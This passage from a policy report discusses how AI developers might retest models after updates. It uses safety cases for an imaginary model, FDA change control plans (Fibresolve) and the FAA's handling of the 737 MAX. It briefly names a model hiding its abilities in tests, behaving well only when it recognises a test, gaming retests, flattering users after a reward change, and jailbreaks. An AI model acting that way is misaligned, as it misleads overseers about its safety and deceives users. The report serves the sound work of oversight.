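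The methods above could work with such a system if the developer froze a copy every night and tested it against the original reference model. Suppose refusals fell by 0.1 percentage points a day. The developer would not detect the decline by comparing each copy with the previous night's, but would stop the system after 20 days if the limit were two points below the reference. The developer would need saved copies to return to, and would have to keep the test prompts out of the system's experience so that it could not learn to pass the tests without becoming safer. If the system learned separately for each customer, each customer would have a different version, and the developer could test only a sample of them.

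### Keeping a safety case up to date

A developer that relies on old test results needs a record of why they still apply. This record can be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A useful safety case lists the assumptions behind each conclusion, so the developer can check which assumptions an update affects.

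For the imaginary Heron 4, part of the case might support the claim that the model gives a novice little practical help with a biological weapon.

| Assumption | Evidence | What would undermine it | First retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model cannot guide a novice through the laboratory work | A trial with novices, using the January weights | New weights, a new research tool or better elicitation | Biology tasks that Heron 4 failed |
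| The safeguards block most attempts to get such help | Attacks on the whole product | New weights, prompts, classifiers or tools, or a new jailbreak | The same attacks, plus new ones |
| The model does not hide its abilities in tests | Results with and without signs of a test | New weights or more evaluation awareness | The same comparison on the new version |

When Heron's developer changed the system prompt in February, it would have had to recheck only the second assumption. The browser added in May affects the first two, because a model that can search for papers may give better laboratory advice. Heron 4.1 affects all three because it has new weights. If it completes laboratory tasks that Heron 4 failed, the first assumption no longer holds and the developer has to repeat the trial with novices. A jailbreak published online can undermine the second assumption even if the developer has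 changed nothing.

This gives the developer a reason for including or omitting each test in an abbreviated retest. It also makes mistakes easier to trace, since an outside reviewer can ask why the developer thought the browser did not matter. But an update can cause harm through something that is not on the list. For example, the April update to GPT-4o would not have changed a safety case built on OpenAI's launch tests for the model. Replays and open-ended testing can reveal some of these gaps, so the developer can add the missing assumption before the next release.

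## How medicine and aviation retest modified products

A developer that keeps its own safety case decides for itself which assumptions an update affects, whereas makers of medical devices and aircraft have to convince a regulator. The Future Society cited both industries as models for AI in *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*. Regulators in both industries allow partial retesting, which has shown some weaknesses in each.

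### Medical software: changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most AI medical devices before they go on sale. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the system is designed for devices that stay largely unchanged, so a maker that wants to alter a device significantly usually has to apply again. The median review took 151 days for AI devices cleared in 2024 through the FDA's most common route, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025).

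Since a change in the law in 2022, a maker can avoid some of these reviews with a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes three parts:

- a list of the specific changes the maker expects to make;
- a protocol for each change, covering the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how users will learn of the update;
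- an assessment of each change's benefits and risks, and of how the tests deal with the risks.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. After that, the maker can make a listed change, run the agreed tests, record the results and release the update without a new application. This exemption does not apply if the update fails a test or the change is not listed. A maker that sells a version departing from the plan risks seizure of the product or a court injunction.

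The FDA recommends that plans contain only a few specific changes, and every change must keep the device within its intended use. The agency thinks it could rarely judge in advance whether a device would remain safe in a new use.

Another rule limits chains of unreviewed comparisons. Many makers bring a device to market by showing that it is equivalent to an older one. If the older device has changed under a plan, the maker must compare the new device with the version that the FDA cleared before those changes. The maker can use the updated version for comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

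### Fibresolve's second version

Fibresolve, made by Imvaria, looks for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring disease of the lungs, in CT scans. Its result is either "Suggestive of IPF" or "Inconclusive". On 7 November, the FDA (2025) cleared a plan that allows Imvaria to change the model architecture, use new training data, and add inputs alongside the scan. The main risk listed in the plan for each change is that Fibresolve becomes less accurate or less able to cope with varied patients. Each modified version must pass statistical tests like those in the original application and do no worse than the previous version.

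Imvaria has since used the plan. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If any of these is missing, the software falls back on version 1. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Imvaria's chief executive, tested both versions on the same 300 patients. The FDA has authorised Fibresolve only for scans with thin slices, which 137 of the patients had.

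| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease correctly flagged, all scans | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
| Patients without it correctly left unflagged, all scans | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |
| Patients with the disease correctly flagged, thin slices | 22 of 40 (55.0%) | 23 of 40 (57.5%) |
| Patients without it correctly left unflagged, thin slices | 80 of 97 (82.5%) | 82 of 97 (84.5%) |

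This was a non-inferiority test with a margin of ten percentage points. The share of sick patients flagged rose by 3.6 points (95% confidence interval −1.2 to +9.1), so version 2 passed comfortably. The two versions gave different results for only ten of the 300 patients, and the published figures imply that version 2 was correct for eight of them. If the versions were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 11% of the time, so the update looks harmless and may be a slight improvement.

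The margin is wide, though. A fall from 41% to 31% would mean missing about a quarter of the patients whom version 1 catches. The plan also refers to "the prior version", which for version 3 could mean version 2, so small losses could add up over successive updates. Fixed minimums of 30% for sick patients and 80% for healthy ones would eventually stop the decline. On thin slices, however, the confidence interval for healthy patients extends down to 76%, so the test does not establish that version 2 meets the 80% minimum on the scans it is meant to read.

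The retest also has the same weakness as the original test. In the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*, reviewers warned that the test scans, which dated from 2005 to 2018, might not represent modern equipment, and they required a further study after launch. Imvaria tested version 2 on the same patients. The result is good evidence that the update did little damage to performance on old scans, but it provides no evidence about how either version performs on new scanners. If Imvaria keeps choosing updates by their results on these 300 patients, later versions may also fit this group better than patients in general.

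### Few plans and little follow-up

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) covers 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had such a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The public documents for 72% of the plans mentioned all four elements that the researchers looked for, including how the maker would notify users.

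Almarie and colleagues found a higher share, with plans for 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%). If both counts were right, the FDA would have approved only 15 plans in 2023 and 2025 together. That would be surprising, since it finalised its guidance in December 2024, so the two teams probably counted differently. Either way, most makers of AI devices do not use a plan.

Dabek and colleagues could not identify what holds makers back. Part of the reason may be that makers have to know their future changes when they apply. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, an article on plans to introduce the same mechanism in the EU, points out that makers of innovative AI devices often don't know what those changes will be. Many companies may also not want to update. *AEGIS* describes marketed AI devices as generally locked after authorisation.

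Very little evidence exists on how devices perform after an update. According to *AEGIS*, the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture a gradual decline in performance because such a decline is not a reportable event. Even the original versions have rarely been tested on patient outcomes, according to the review *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. So although the Fibresolve comparison is a useful example of the procedure, nobody can yet show that devices with plans stay as safe as devices whose makers apply again for each change.

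### Aircraft: the changed-product rule

Before an aircraft design can enter service in the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must issue a type certificate confirming that it meets the safety rules. Until the early 1940s, a company that changed a design, for instance by fitting a different engine, had to apply for a new certificate and meet the standards then in force. The FAA did not consider this unreasonable at the time, because the standards changed slowly.

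Manufacturers could later amend an old certificate and keep many of the old standards. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) explains that the agency tightened this system in 2000 because small approved changes had added up to significant differences from the original product.

Under the current rule, *Designation of applicable regulations* in the eCFR (the official online code of federal rules), a change and the areas it affects must by default meet the requirements in force on the date of the application. The manufacturer can use older requirements where the FAA finds that the change is not significant, where the change does not affect a part, or where meeting the newer requirements would be impractical or would add little to safety.

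The FAA has to consider a change together with all earlier relevant changes, which makes it harder to split a large change into small ones. According to the copy of the rule on LegalFix, a legal reference site, a change is automatically significant if the aircraft no longer has the same general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. The eCFR's *Changes requiring a new type certificate* requires a new certificate when a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate substantially the whole design again.

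### What the 737 MAX inquiries found

The first Boeing 737 received its type certificate in 1967. Boeing gave later versions larger engines and a new wing. In March 2017 the FAA certified the 737 MAX, which had even larger engines, by amending the same certificate. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

The FAA required the MAX to meet most of the rules in force when Boeing applied, not just the standards of 1967. It allowed some exceptions, including one that let Boeing keep an older system of cockpit alerts.

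The hazard arose from several changes combined. The new engines sat higher and further forward, which affected how the aircraft handled with its nose high. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. At first MCAS worked only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and could move the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later extended it to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and let it act on a single sensor's reading. In both crashes, a false reading from that sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly.

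An international panel of aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA and Boeing had followed the changed-product process. The panel thought the process worked for separate changes but dealt poorly with their cumulative effects, interactions between systems, and the demands on pilots. It recommended that regulators assess how every change affects the whole aircraft, including its crew. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested how pilots reacted when MCAS moved the stabiliser by mistake, but without the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off.

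The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA's certification engineers updated safety documents after it made MCAS more powerful. The agency's flight-test staff knew of the change, but key engineers did not. By late 2016 the FAA had handed 79 of the 91 certification plans for the aircraft back to Boeing, where employees checked the work on the agency's behalf.

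Boeing had a commercial reason to make the differences look small, because airlines wanted pilots of earlier 737s to fly the MAX without simulator training. The House transportation committee published the minutes of a 2013 meeting at which Boeing staff worried that presenting MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and more training. The staff proposed describing it as an addition to an existing system.

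None of the inquiries blamed the crashes on the changed-product rule alone. Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors, including a badly calibrated sensor, missing maintenance records, the crew's handling of the emergency and the absence of MCAS from the pilots' manual. Ethiopia's investigators blamed MCAS, while American investigators thought the report should also have considered the crew's actions. A committee appointed by the US transportation secretary concluded that certifying the MAX as a new type would not necessarily have made it safer. That is plausible, because reviewers working from the same incomplete documents could have missed the same hazard in a full review.

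### Where the comparison is weak

Fibresolve answers one question about one kind of scan, so its maker can list both ways it can be wrong. Users may ask a chatbot for a poem, help with a tax return or instructions for making a nerve agent, and the possible failures are too varied to list in full. This would make it hard to write a plan limited to one intended use. The Congressional Research Service reported in June 2026 that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI, which produces text or images.

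Aircraft engineers also have decades of accident investigations to learn from, and MCAS still surprised them. Developers of frontier models have a much shorter record, and their models raise two problems that barely exist in medicine or aviation. Attackers search for weaknesses and change their methods when one stops working. A language model might also recognise a test and behave well only for that reason, which a lung classifier cannot do.

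The third difference is that regulators make the decisions in medicine and aviation, whereas AI developers usually classify their own updates first. The FDA approves the plan and the FAA decides which changes are significant, although the FAA left much of the checking of the 737 MAX to Boeing.

Some of the differences suggest that AI needs more retesting than medicine or aviation does, while others make the existing procedures impractical for AI. At the pace of autumn 2026, OpenAI would make seven more releases during the 151 days that the FDA's ordinary process would take to review one.

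### What AI developers could copy

Specifying changes in advance would suit that pace better, because the slow outside review happens once and the tests for each update can be quick. The EU's AI Act already has such an exemption for high-risk AI systems, a category separate from general-purpose models. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, it covers changes that the provider defined at the first assessment, but the law does not specify how detailed the definition must be. For the imaginary Heron 4, part of a plan might look like this:

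| Planned change | Likely harm | Test against Heron 4 | Result that requires a full assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number format with fewer bits | Answers to a few requests that Heron 4 refused | The same harmful requests in both formats, compared one by one | More new answers than the plan allows |
| Post-training to reduce refusals of harmless questions | More help with harmful requests, more flattery | Harmful requests, replayed conversations and a test for flattery | A loss greater than the margin on any test |
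| Web browser, new reward signal or anything else not listed | Not assessed | None agreed | The change itself |

The last row matters most. A plan that allowed only retraining on fresh data would not have covered the thumbs-up signal that OpenAI added to GPT-4o. OpenAI would have had to apply for an exception and write down what the signal might make worse, and flattery was not hard to predict. The plan would still have failed if neither OpenAI nor the reviewers had thought of flattery.

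A fixed reference version is the easiest part to copy, since a developer only has to keep the old weights and rerun the same tests on them. The FDA's rule is also better in that the reference moves forward only after the regulator has reviewed a newer product, while under Anthropic's current policy the company's own system card can provide the new baseline. The MAX shows that a fixed reference is not enough if testers compare the versions one feature at a time, so some tests would have to cover the whole product, with its tools, memory and instructions all switched on.

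Outside review of the classification would be the hardest to introduce, because it would take the decision away from the company that wants to release the model. It would not have to delay every update, since a reviewer could approve the categories in advance and then check a sample of the developer's decisions, including some that the developer considered trivial. But the reviewer would need direct access to the training records and test results. The FAA had the legal power to stop the 737 MAX, but its engineers were still judging an earlier version of MCAS.
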